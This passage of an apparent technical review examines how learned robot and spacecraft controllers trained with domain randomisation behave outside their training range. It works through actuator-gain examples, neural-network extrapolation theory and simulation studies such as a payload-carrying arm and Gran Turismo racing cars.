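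Stopping training early can act like a fixed penalty. Suppose gradient descent on the unpenalised mean squared error starts from $k = 0$ with a step size of 0.05. After 20 updates, the gain is 0.830 and the loop is stable up to 2.41. After 80 updates, the gain is 0.923 and the stability limit has fallen back to 2.17. If the larger data set in the spacecraft experiment also meant more updates, those updates could have caused a similar drop even if the extra examples contained nothing new.

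More training data can move the limit inwards in one machine and outwards in another, depending on how the machine fails. For an actuator weaker than any in training, say $b = 0.2$, the higher gain at $N = 64$ helps because it corrects the error slightly faster. In some plants a low gain is the main danger. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose error grows by 5% per step without control. A designer who believes the growth is 1% and puts a heavy penalty on commands arrives at a gain of 0.0424, which is so small that the error still grows by about 0.8% per step. If more data weakened a fixed penalty in this plant, the gain would rise and the controller would tolerate faster growth than before.

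### What a network does past its last data point

A learned controller is usually a neural network, which can vary its response with the parameter in ways a single gain cannot. Its behavior outside the range of its training data depends partly on the functions it is built from. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. With one input, such a network computes straight segments joined at breakpoints. Training places the breakpoints where the data bend. With no data beyond the last point to fit, training has nothing to place a breakpoint for, so the last segment continues in a straight line.

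Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) for two-layer ReLU networks, assuming infinite width and infinitely small learning steps. Along any straight line out from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the deviation from that constant shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. In experiments with ordinary networks, the output began to straighten almost as soon as the input left the training range.

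More data does not change this pattern, but it does change the slope of the last segment. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ on $[-3, 3]$ with small ReLU networks that could have at most 12 breakpoints. As they raised the number of evenly spaced training points from 5 to 10, 25 and 150, the networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 breakpoints, and the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data added almost no segments, and the error fell mainly because the existing ones were better placed.

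Outside the range, such a network can normally do no better than continue along the tangent at $x = 3$, which has slope 6. Its prediction is then $6x - 9$, and the error is $(x-3)^2$, or 1 at $x = 4$ and 9 at $x = 6$. If the last segment has width $h$ and meets the curve at both ends, its slope is $6 - h$ and the error at $x = 6$ is $9 + 3h$. Better placement of the segments near the edge shrinks $h$, so more data can bring the error down towards 9, but not to zero.

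Networks built from other units fail differently. In the same study, the output of a network of sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of a network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU units common in language models, kept growing on both sides but far too slowly. At $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000, it was about 1,100.

The same geometry applies to the illustrative actuator. If a policy knows $b$ exactly, its ideal gain follows the curve $1/b$. Suppose a ReLU network learns this curve on $[0.5, 1.5]$, and its last segment has width $h$ and meets the curve at both ends. If that segment continues beyond the training range, it reaches zero at $b = 3 - h$. For any stronger actuator, the gain is negative and the controller pushes the wrong way.

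The limit is 2.5 with $h = 0.5$ and 2.9 with $h = 0.1$. Both are better than the fixed gain's limit of 2.17. More data helps here by shortening the last segment, but the limit cannot pass 3 because training does not make the network's output bend where there is no data.

### How an unseen parameter gets a familiar code

That calculation gave the policy the true value of $b$. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, the policy instead receives a code, which the encoder supplies during training and the adaptation module estimates afterwards. For a parameter value outside the envelope, either network may produce the same code as for a value inside it, and the policy will then respond as if the parameter had the inside value.

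Suppose the code is an estimate of $b$ and the policy's gain is one divided by that estimate.

| Controller's response to $b$ above 1.5 | Gain | Stable up to $b$ = |
|---|---|---|
| Module outputs the edge of the envelope, 1.5 | 0.667 | 3.00 |
| Module outputs the centre of the envelope, 1.0 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| No module, best fixed gain | 0.923 | 2.17 |

The module might output the edge value if its output units saturate, or something near the centre if it falls back on an average. Rocha and colleagues discuss a finding by Kang and colleagues that the outputs of networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar, and that this constant is close to the best single guess for the training data. Kang's team saw this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers. Those networks weren't adaptation modules, so the parallel is only suggestive.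 If a module did behave this way, adaptation would be worse than no adaptation for $b$ between 2 and 2.17.

The module's estimate can be even further off when the actuator is reversed. Suppose training includes only positive values of $b$. One module could estimate $b$ by dividing the change in the error by the command. Another could do the same but ignore the signs. Inside the envelope the two give identical answers, so training does not favor either. At $b = -1$, the module that ignores signs outputs the code for $b = 1$. The policy then applies a gain of 1, and the error doubles at every step. No amount of data from inside the envelope can expose the mistake, because both modules fit all of it equally well.

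When readings are noisy, extra data can do harm. Suppose the module estimates $b$ from a single reading whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate. With unlimited data, the ideal module outputs the average of the training values of $b$, weighted by how likely each was to produce that reading. These values all lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the output does too. For example, the module outputs 1.41 for a reading of 2.3.

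A cruder module that fits the best straight line through the training data outputs 1.63. It is less accurate inside the training range but closer to the truth outside it. If the actuator's true strength is 2.3, both modules overshoot, and after one step the cruder module leaves 42% of the error while the ideal one leaves 63%. A network that starts close to a straight line and approaches the ideal as it gets more data would therefore get worse at $b = 2.3$ while improving inside the range.

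It is unclear how much this matters for a real robot. Kumar and colleagues' module uses 50 past states and actions, which should determine the parameters much more precisely than one noisy reading. When there is very little noise, histories typical of $b = 2.3$ almost never occur in training, so the training loss hardly constrains the module's output for them.

### When extrapolation provably works

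Networks can sometimes extrapolate. Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for doing so exactly. The network must be able to represent the true relationship, and the data must rule out every other relationship it can represent. A ReLU network can learn $|x|$ from a limited interval around zero and continue it correctly outside that interval, because the function consists of two straight lines and the data include points from both. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three, it cannot infer where the others are.

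For linear relationships, Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network converges to the correct function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In this case, more data from inside the range does improve predictions outside it. But errors outside the range were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training or allowed some inputs to take only negative values. A randomisation program that never varies a certain friction coefficient leaves a similar gap in the training data.

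Smooth relationships can also permit extrapolation, even if they are not linear, but this doesn't follow from the usual guarantees for new conditions. Those guarantees bound the error on the test distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a term for the distance between the two distributions. More training data can reduce the first term but not the second, so the bound can't fall below the distance term. The true error may still fall, since the bound is only an upper limit.

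Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove stronger guarantees for a class of very smooth functions. The functions must be holomorphic, which means that they remain well behaved when their inputs take complex values in a region around the real ones. Training examples come from a box in which every input runs from −1 to 1, and the test cases can come from anywhere in a larger box. If the function is smooth enough for the size of the larger box, the error there falls with the number of examples $m$ at a rate of

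$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1 - 1/p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

The number $p$ reflects how smooth the function is. With $p = 1/2$, the error falls almost in proportion to $1/m$.

The smoothness condition becomes demanding quickly. If every input can run from $-\omega$ to $\omega$ at test time, the condition includes

$$\left(\zeta^{\,2/p - 1} - 1\right)\sum_i \beta_i < \varepsilon, \qquad \zeta = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}.$$

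Here $\beta_i$ describes how sensitive the function is to the $i$-th input, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed allowance. For $p = 1/2$, the sum of sensitivities must stay below $0.36\varepsilon$ to widen the box by 10%, and below $0.06\varepsilon$ to widen it by 50%. Functions that depend only weakly on most of their inputs can satisfy this, and those weakly influential inputs can then go much further out of range than the others.

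Adcock and colleagues also tested the idea on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error outside the training distribution fell as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than the error inside. "Stable" in their theorems means that noise in the training data is not greatly amplified in the predictions, not that a machine settles down. The theorems do not cover feedback, where a controller's errors affect its next measurement.

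The actuator example shows where such guarantees stop applying. The ideal gain $1/b$ is smooth for positive $b$ but grows without bound as $b$ approaches 0, which is one unit below the centre of the envelope. For polynomials fitted to the envelope (strictly, for truncated Chebyshev series), this means that adding degrees also stops reducing the error one unit above the centre, at $b = 2$. Each added degree shrinks the error by about a quarter at $b = 1.8$ but increases it by about a third at $b = 2.3$. An engineer who used more flexible polynomials as more data arrived would therefore get better results up to $b = 2$ and worse ones beyond. A reversed actuator has negative $b$, on the other side of the singularity at 0, so the gain's smoothness for positive $b$ gives no way to extrapolate to the correct negative gain.

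### Where the theory of domain randomisation puts the real system

The theorems about domain randomisation itself mostly avoid extrapolation by assuming that the real system is covered. In their work on policy gradients for LQR, Fujinami and colleagues draw $M$ systems from a fixed distribution and bound the cost of training on that sample instead of on the whole distribution. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the excess cost is at most

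$$\epsilon + 200\sqrt{\frac{J}{M}\log\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the remaining optimisation error and $J$ is the lowest achievable cost on any one system in the distribution. Four times as many draws halve the second term. But the excess is an average over the training distribution, so the bound has no bearing on a system outside it.

Even inside the training range, the proof holds only if the sampled systems are nearly identical. Any two can differ by at most about two millionths, in units where the noise and the penalty on commands both equal one, so a range like $[0.5, 1.5]$ is far too wide. This limit probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of the algorithm, because in Fujinami and colleagues' simulations, training never failed because the systems were too different, unless no single gain could stabilise them all. They trained a controller for a pendulum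 with mass and length between 0.75 and 1.25, and training on more sampled pendulums lowered the average cost over that range.

In Fujinami and colleagues' paper on sample efficiency, "more data" means more experiments on the real machine. The designer uses $N$ experiments to estimate the machine's parameters, then randomises over a region around the estimate that shrinks as $N$ grows. With enough experiments, the excess cost on the real machine falls in proportion to $1/N$. This works because the measurements shift the training range to cover the real machine's parameters, which drawing more simulated samples from a fixed range would not do.

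The proof relies on the region containing the true parameters with high probability, and Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the model is wrong. They also could not rule out that, when the region is large, the controller performs well over most of it but very badly near the real system.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a similar approach that fits the randomisation distribution to recorded data from the real system. The fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows, provided that some setting of the simulator matches reality, the data contain enough information to identify that setting, and some technical conditions hold.

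If the recordings are less informative, the distribution approaches a set of simulator settings that fit them equally well. In the actuator example, a recording with no commands would fit every value of $b$. If no setting matches reality, the method still converges to the best available fit, but a policy trained on that fit may not work.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) shows that transfer can succeed without any real data when the real system is one of the candidate simulators. Its analysis also highlights the value of policies with memory. Fickinger and colleagues restate the result as a bound on lost performance that, for a finite set of clearly different candidates, grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidates. Adding candidates to make sure the real system is among them therefore weakens the guarantee.

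When there are many parameters, as in Peng and colleagues' puck task, the training samples can also be too sparse to help. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that a uniform draw then has an exponentially small chance of landing close to the real system.

### Which results predict harm

The predictions for more data from a fixed envelope differ considerably:

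| Mechanism or result | Expected effect outside the envelope |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty or early stopping in the actuator example | Harm for strong actuators, benefit for weak ones |
| Noisy adaptation module that approaches the training average | Harm, if the less trained module extrapolated better |
| Polynomials that become more flexible with more data | Benefit up to $b = 2$, harm beyond |
| ReLU network that continues its last segment | Limited benefit, then none |
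| Module that cannot distinguish a reversed actuator | No benefit |
| Guarantees with a fixed distance term | No benefit promised beyond that term |
| LQR theory with a fixed training distribution | No prediction |
| Linear or very smooth relationships that meet the stated conditions | Benefit |

The predictions that more data harms a trained controller all come from small worked examples, and none of the theorems about domain randomisation or neural networks described here proves them. The examples show that more data can do harm even when the data have no faults. In each example, the harm depends on something else changing as the data grow: the relative weight of a penalty, the number of updates, or how closely the model fits the training distribution.

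Experimenters can control for the first two causes by scaling the penalty with the number of draws and fixing the number of updates. If performance outside the envelope still falls across many seeds, a closer fit to the envelope becomes a more plausible cause. They could then replace the module's estimate with the true code. If the drop disappears, the estimate was causing it, and if it remains, the policy itself has become worse at handling unfamiliar parameters.

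## Simulation experiments that vary the width of the training range

The direct way to measure what breadth does is to train the same algorithm on several ranges and test every resulting controller on the same settings. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues did this for 18 simulated tasks in which simple bodies walk, hop, balance a pole or spin an object. They compared five widths. At the first, called nominal, every parameter kept its usual value. At the other four, the program multiplied each of five parameters by a random factor from these ranges:

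| Range | Mass | Joint damping | Actuator strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

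The shifted test ran every controller for ten episodes in each of the same 15 settings, picked from the last row. These settings lie outside the narrow range on all five parameters and inside the broad and extensive ranges. A second test used 15 settings close to the usual values, within the narrow range.

The comparison covers three training algorithms. PPO learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, SAC also reuses older data, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the machine and plans with it. Randomisation did not consistently favour any of them.

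### Wide ranges did not consistently win

On the shifted test, the broad and extensive controllers did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate ones, although only the broad and extensive controllers had trained on the whole region it covers. This counts against Shojaei's conclusion, drawn from the spacecraft result, that training on a wider range improves generalisation. On finger-spin, where a two-jointed finger keeps a hinged body turning, narrow training gave strong results with all three algorithms, even though every test setting lay outside the narrow range. On the test near the usual values, narrow randomisation often improved on no randomisation, and widening the range further could reduce the gain.

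Some variation in training often helps. Randomising substantially improved the controllers trained with SAC for standing and walking, for instance. Widening the range further can help or harm, depending on the task and the algorithm, so the results support a weaker claim than Shojaei's.

Hamed and colleagues describe the shifted test as partly outside the moderate range, which covers between a third and a half of the test's values on each parameter. If the program draws the five values independently and uniformly, only about one test setting in 80 falls inside the moderate range on all five, so most likely none of the 15 did. Any success of the moderate controllers on this test was therefore probably extrapolation too, on at least one parameter.

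A similar calculation suggests why covering the test settings may not be enough. The chance that a draw from the broad range lands in the region of the shifted test is the product of five shares, one per parameter:

$$0.50 \times 0.47 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.67 \approx 0.03.$$

The extensive range covers the whole test region, but only about 0.002 of its draws, or one in 500, fall there. These shares exaggerate the shortage, since a network also learns from nearby settings, but they show how quickly data become sparse when five ranges widen together.

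Hamed and colleagues give two reasons why training on a wider range hurts performance: the data become less concentrated, and the learning problem becomes harder. More training would help with the first, but would help less with the second if one policy has to serve conflicting conditions, as in the example of the single actuator gain. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train on the extensive range for several times longer and see whether the disadvantage disappears. If it did, the value of a wide range would depend on having enough training data to cover it.

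The way controllers were selected also limits what the study can show. Hamed and colleagues trained with six seeds but used only the best-performing run in each transfer test, and the boxes in their plots show variation over the 15 settings, not over seeds. If scores vary between seeds following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of six will on average score about $1.3\sigma$ above the mean, so the plots show unusually good runs rather than typical ones. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about $0.9\sigma$, compared with $0.6\sigma$ for the difference between two six-seed averages, so small differences between neighbouring widths could easily be noise. The lack of a consistent advantage for wide ranges is more believable because it holds over several tasks and three algorithms.

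### A robot arm with loads heavier than in training

*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) reports error figures inside and outside the training range for a simulated two-joint arm that carries a payload along a set path. A classical adaptive controller, the Slotine–Li law, provides most of the control. A learned policy adds a correction of up to 10 newton-metres at each joint, and a safety filter, or shield, checks the result.

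The shield relies on a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere. If $V$ keeps falling, the arm is settling. The shield requires it to fall at a minimum rate $\alpha$:

$$\dot V + \alpha V \le 0.$$

The rate of change $\dot V$ depends linearly on the torque $\tau$, so the condition takes the form $b^\top \tau \le c$, where $b$ and $c$ depend on the arm's current state. When a proposed torque breaks the condition, the shield applies the smallest change that restores it:

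$$\tau^* = \tau - \frac{\max(0,\; b^\top \tau - c)}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\, b.$$

Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested two versions of the controller, an earlier one trained on payloads from 0 to 0.8 kg and a later one trained on payloads from 0 to 1.5 kg. The table gives the tracking error in radians at normal friction, averaged over five test seeds. They trained only one controller per version, so these seeds do not capture variation between training runs.

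| Payload (kg) | Slotine–Li alone | Trained on 0–0.8 kg | Trained on 0–1.5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.416 | 22.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.370 | 3.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.194 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.527 | 0.491 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.687 | 0.637 |
| 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.754 (outside) | 0.723 |
| 1.2 | 0.626 | 0.806 (outside) | 0.794 |
| 2.0 | 0.774 | 0.976 (outside) | No figure |

The earlier controller's error did not jump at the edge of its training range. It rose by 0.160 between 0.6 and 0.8 kg, inside the range, and by only 0.067 between 0.8 and 1.0 kg, just outside it. At 2.0 kg, two and a half times the heaviest training load, the controller tracked poorly but had not lost control of the arm.

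Most of the decline outside the range probably has little to do with extrapolation, because heavier payloads make tracking harder for both controllers. From 0.8 to 2.0 kg, the learned controller's error rose by 42%, while the error of the Slotine–Li law, which has no training range, rose by 49%. The learned correction was already doing harm at 0.6 kg, well inside the range, and its relative disadvantage was slightly smaller at 2.0 kg than at 0.8 kg.

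The two versions also allow a rough comparison of a narrow and a wide training range. Payloads of 1.0 and 1.2 kg are outside the earlier version's range and inside the later version's, but the later version's errors at those payloads were only 4% and 1.5% lower. This is weak evidence about the effect of range width, because the versions also differed in how training sampled the payloads and in whether it penalised violations of the shield's condition. Training was also short. The later version was taken from episode 49, after about ten episodes at each of its five payload levels, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini say it had not seen enough heavy loads.

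The only abrupt failure occurred inside the training range, at zero payload, where the later controller's error reached 22.1 radians, more than 40 times that of the classical law. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this largely to the shield. In some states $b$ is close to zero, and dividing by $\lVert b \rVert^2$ turns small numerical errors into large torques. Switching off the shield in those states reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the learned policy probably also contributed. With five times the friction, the error at zero payload was only 0.584 radians.

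They attribute the good result at 0.4 kg to the training payloads being centred there. This does not quite fit the five levels they list, which range from 0 to 1.5 kg and average 0.74 kg.

These tests also show that a robustness test can easily stay inside the training range. The paper cites 80 runs as evidence that the controller did not diverge at payloads of at least 0.4 kg, even "out-of-distribution" ones. But those runs used the later controller, whose heaviest test payload was also its heaviest training payload, and 20 of them used payloads below 0.4 kg. The evidence for stability outside the range comes from the earlier controller's runs at payloads up to 2.0 kg. Another test, on a seven-jointed arm, used payloads from 0 to 5 kg in both training and evaluation. The error varied by less than 2% between payloads, so the controller was consistent within that range, but the test did not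 include heavier payloads.

### Racing cars unlike those in training

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested controllers on simulated cars that differ in many ways at once, using the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They scored each of the game's roughly 500 cars by how unusual it was in features such as mass, length, weight distribution and engine power. They trained on the most typical 400 or so and tested on the 100 or so most unusual, including a tiny kart and a heavy pickup truck. A car can be unusual because one feature is extreme or because the combination is rare, so the test mixes values outside the training range with new combinations of values inside it.

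SPARC is a variant of Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method Shojaei used. It trains the encoder and the adaptation module at the same time, rather than the encoder first, and uses the module's estimates to control the car throughout.

The table gives the percentage of cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training seeds. In each cell, the first number is for the training cars and the second for the unusual ones.

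| Information available while driving | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements only | 100 → 95.2 | 95.9 → 81.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Measurements and recent history | 99.7 → 92.6 | 97.5 → 86.7 | 100 → 99.3 |
| Code from history, Rapid Motor Adaptation | 99.8 → 97.1 | 88.0 → 78.0 | 99.8 → 100 |
| Code from history, SPARC | 99.8 → 98.1 | 95.9 → 89.0 | 100 → 100 |
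| Measurements and the car's true features | 100 → 90.9 | 99.3 → 89.6 | 100 → 85.3 |

SPARC lost less than two points on Grand Valley and about seven on the Nürburgring, a 25 km circuit where a single mistake can end the lap. Grooten and colleagues suggest that SPARC beats Rapid Motor Adaptation because the older method fits its module to one saved encoder, which may have quirks, but they do not test this directly. On the Nürburgring, the older method was also eight points worse than SPARC on the training cars, so most of its 11-point deficit on the unusual cars does not come from a failure to extrapolate.

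Controllers that received the car's true features (last row) were the fastest on the training cars, but on two of the three tracks they finished fewer laps with unusual cars than controllers that received only the current measurements. This fits the idea that a policy can respond badly to an unfamiliar code even when the code is correct, a problem that controllers without the features avoid. The evidence is limited, because three seeds give a wide margin of error (the standard error of the 85.3% is 5.8 points) and because the true features did help on the Nürburgring.

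A second experiment on a single car comes closer to changing one parameter at a time. The car's engine power and mass ranged from 75% to 125% of their usual values in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. The published percentages are consistent with a grid in steps of 5%, which has 121 settings inside the training range and 320 outside it. With three seeds, that makes 960 tests outside the range. SPARC failed in one of them and Rapid Motor Adaptation failed in eight. Neither failed inside the range.

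Lap times were also only slightly worse outside the training range. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better, and count an unfinished lap as 2.0. SPARC's average rose from 0.981 inside the range to 0.991 outside, and Rapid Motor Adaptation's rose from 0.981 to 1.000. The eight unfinished laps account for more than 40% of Rapid Motor Adaptation's increase, and they occurred in the most difficult corner of the grid, where the car was light and the engine powerful. Most of the region outside the range was almost as easy to drive as the inside, but some controllers could not drive in a small part of it.

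The team also tested a change that training had not randomised, a March 2025 update that altered the game's physics. Controllers trained before the update drove the 103 unusual cars on Grand Valley under the new physics. SPARC finished with 100 of them, compared with 101 before the update. Rapid Motor Adaptation fell from 98 to 84, and the controller with only current measurements fell from 96 to 77. The reported percentages match whole numbers of cars, which suggests one trained controller per method, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

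Simulated walking bodies gave a less clear result. The experiment used five seeds, varied the wind during training, and tested on a range twice as wide. On HalfCheetah, a running body, SPARC's average return outside the training range was 10,018 and Rapid Motor Adaptation's was 9,034. The standard errors are 476 and 634, so the difference could be due to chance.

Grooten and colleagues did not vary the width of any training range, so their results cannot show how much width contributed. They do show that controllers trained on the same range can differ considerably outside it, which means width cannot be the only factor.

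### Learned optimisers on larger problems

A learned policy can also control a computation. Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou (2026), in *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers*, trained small networks to control COSMO, an algorithm that solves optimisation problems by repeated approximation. At each iteration, the network takes the current estimate and its remaining errors as input and sets how heavily the next update penalises violated constraints and how far that update moves the estimate.

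For each type of problem, a policy trained on about 100 examples solved all 20 new problems that were five times larger and all 20 that were ten times larger. The table compares the policies' median number of iterations with that of the best hand-tuned settings.

| Problem | Size relative to training | Hand-tuned | Learned | Median speed-up in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-cut (splitting a network in two) | 1× | 216 | 86 | 2.5× |
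| | 10× | 593 | 316 | 1.9× |
| Robust Kalman filtering (tracking from noisy data) | 1× | 318 | 25 | 12.5× |
| | 10× | 320 | 66 | 4.8× |
| Robust predictive control (planning under uncertainty) | 1× | 66 | 16 | 4.2× |
| | 10× | 43 | 14 | 2.6× |

The learned policy's advantage over the hand-tuned solver shrank in every case, but only the filtering problem gives clear evidence that the policy has trouble outside its training range. In filtering, the larger problems were no harder for the hand-tuned solver, but the learned policy needed more than twice as many iterations. In predictive control, the learned policy did as well as before, and the hand-tuned solver got faster. In max-cut, larger problems were harder for both, though the learned policy's iteration count grew somewhat more.

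This success does not transfer easily to physical machines. COSMO stops only when the remaining errors are below a tolerance, so in these tests a poor choice by the policy slowed the solver but did not produce a wrong answer. A spacecraft has no comparable check, because a bad command turns the craft before anyone can measure its effect. Problem size is also not a physical parameter. Still, the policies trained at one size and worked at ten times that size, which shows that a broad training range is not always necessary. They probably succeeded because the solver's errors shrink in a similar way on small and large problems.

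### What separates gradual decline from a cliff

No experiment here varies the possible causes one at a time, but the results point to several.

How sharply performance drops outside the training range seems to depend mostly on how much damage the learned part can do. In the arm, the learned policy only corrects a controller that already works, and in COSMO it only adjusts the solver. Performance declined gradually in both. In the racing game, the network has full control and may fail to finish a lap with a difficult car. However, a safeguard does not guarantee a gradual decline, since the arm's worst failure came largely from its shield.

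Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, also limit the learned correction, but their system learns it after the fault occurs. The base policy trains on a healthy machine and then stays fixed. During operation, a second controller compares the joints' movements with a recording of healthy movement, gradually learns corrections from the error, and adds them to the base policy's commands. These corrections have a fixed maximum size and fade out when performance is normal. With moderate faults, the method raised the return by up to 66% on HalfCheetah and 53% on a simulated humanoid, and the benefit declined gradually with more severe faults.

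The base policy trained without faults, so every fault in that test is outside its training range. For a baseline trained on randomised faults, the test would measure extrapolation only if the test faults were outside the ranges it trained on. Otherwise, the comparison would be between a policy adapting to a new fault and one that had already practised on similar faults.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also block any correction that opposes the base policy's command. This keeps the second controller from counteracting the first, but it would be a serious handicap with a reversed actuator, because the right correction would then oppose the command. A method can therefore handle weak actuators well and still fail abruptly when an actuator is reversed.

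The direction in which a parameter leaves the training range also matters. SPARC and Rapid Motor Adaptation coped with a car at half its usual mass or one and a half times its usual power over most of the grid, and their failures clustered where both changes made the car harder to hold on the road. A single measure of distance from the training range would not show this pattern. An average over the whole outside region, such as SPARC's 99.9%, would also be misleading if the real machine's parameters fell where the failures clustered.

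Finally, the choice of measure and the spacing of the tests can both make a decline look smooth or sudden. Lap time changes gradually until the car leaves the road, whereas lap completion is all or nothing. The arm's results outside the training range show a smooth decline, but the test loads were 0.2 kg apart, so there could still be a narrow band of instability between two of them. With the later controller, the error fell from 3.60 to 0.194 between neighbouring test loads. To establish whether a decline is sudden, an experimenter needs closely spaced tests and a continuous measure alongside the success rate.

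### Widening the range only where it helps

If a wide training range has drawbacks, it makes sense to widen the range selectively. In most early work on randomisation, including visual randomisation, a designer fixed the ranges in advance. Two methods from 2019 began to automate the choice. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widened a parameter's range once the policy did well at its edge. Active domain randomisation kept the outer limits fixed and learned to sample more often from the settings that changed the machine's behaviour most.

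Danesh and colleagues instead use recordings from the target machine to decide when to stop widening. Their method trains several critics to estimate future reward and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. It starts with data from the unaltered simulator and a second set from a simulator with one slightly randomised parameter. On the first set, the critics learn in the usual way. On the second, training adds a penalty for each critic $Q_i$:

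$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

Here $y_i$ is the value that the critic would ordinarily learn to predict, and $\delta$ sets how far from $y_i$ the penalty extends. The penalty is greatest when $Q_i = y_i$, so it pushes the critics' predictions away from $y_i$ on the newly randomised data. The critics are meant to agree on familiar conditions and disagree just beyond them.

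The program then computes the variance of the critics' estimates on the recordings from the target machine. If the variance is above a threshold, the program moves the second data set into the ordinary training data, widens the range, collects new data there and trains again. When the variance falls below the threshold, the program stops widening the range and the policy is ready for use. If the variance never falls below the threshold, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping and reconsidering either the choice of parameters or the recordings.

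This avoids training on a wider range than the target needs. It also changes the problem, because the aim is to bring the target inside the training range before the controller runs on it. That works for a robot whose owner can record some data in advance, but it is less useful for a fault nobody has seen yet, which is the situation Shojaei's spacecraft controller is meant to handle.

The stopping rule also depends on the critics disagreeing whenever conditions are unfamiliar. Danesh and colleagues support this with a proposition that any change in the parameters must change the correct values by at least a proportional amount. As stated, that cannot hold for every parameter, since changing one that has no effect on motion or reward leaves the correct values unchanged. Even when the correct values do change, critics trained on the same data can agree on a wrong estimate. Low variance among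 the critics is therefore a reason to try the policy cautiously, but the policy still needs a direct test on the target machine.

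## Experiments that add data without widening the range

To test how the amount of training data affects a controller outside its training range, an experiment has to keep the parameter distribution fixed, train controllers on different amounts of data from it, and test them all on parameters beyond the range. Few control experiments do all three. Robotics researchers often measure how performance grows with data, but most also add new environments or test under conditions much like those in training. None of the robot experiments below varies how many values of a physical parameter, such as friction or actuator gain, are sampled in training and then tests on values known to lie beyond the range. The evidence on robots is therefore indirect, and the cleanest measurements come from supervised learning.

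The gap between inside and outside scores can grow even when more data does not make the controller worse outside the envelope. Suppose a controller succeeds in 80% of trials inside the envelope and 60% outside. If more data raises these scores to 95% and 65%, the gap grows by ten points although the controller has improved in both regions. If the scores become 90% and 60%, the gap grows by the same amount although the outside score is unchanged. If they become 85% and 50%, outside performance has fallen. Only a fall in the outside score would match what Shojaei reported for four times the data.

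### What extra draws correct

Drawing more distinct parameter sets has one proven benefit, which is to limit overfitting to the sampled simulators. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate of the score the simulation optimisation bias. For $n$ draws it is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \ge 0.$$

The first term is the best score any policy can reach on $n$ sampled simulators, averaged over many such samples. The second is the best score any policy can reach over the whole distribution. The bias cannot be negative, because the optimiser can pick a new policy for each sample in the first term but must use a single policy for all of them in the second.

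The bias also cannot grow with $n$. The average score over $n+1$ simulators equals the average of $n+1 $ smaller averages, each of which omits one simulator. A single policy used for all these smaller sets cannot score higher on average than policies chosen separately for each set.

Muratore and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop training. Their program trains a candidate policy on some sampled simulators and several reference policies on fresh samples. It then compares the candidate with each reference policy on the simulators used to train that reference, and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average shortfall. If the bound exceeds a chosen threshold, the program samples more simulators and repeats the process. In nine training runs on a simulated device that balances a ball on a plate, the bound fell as the number of simulators grew.

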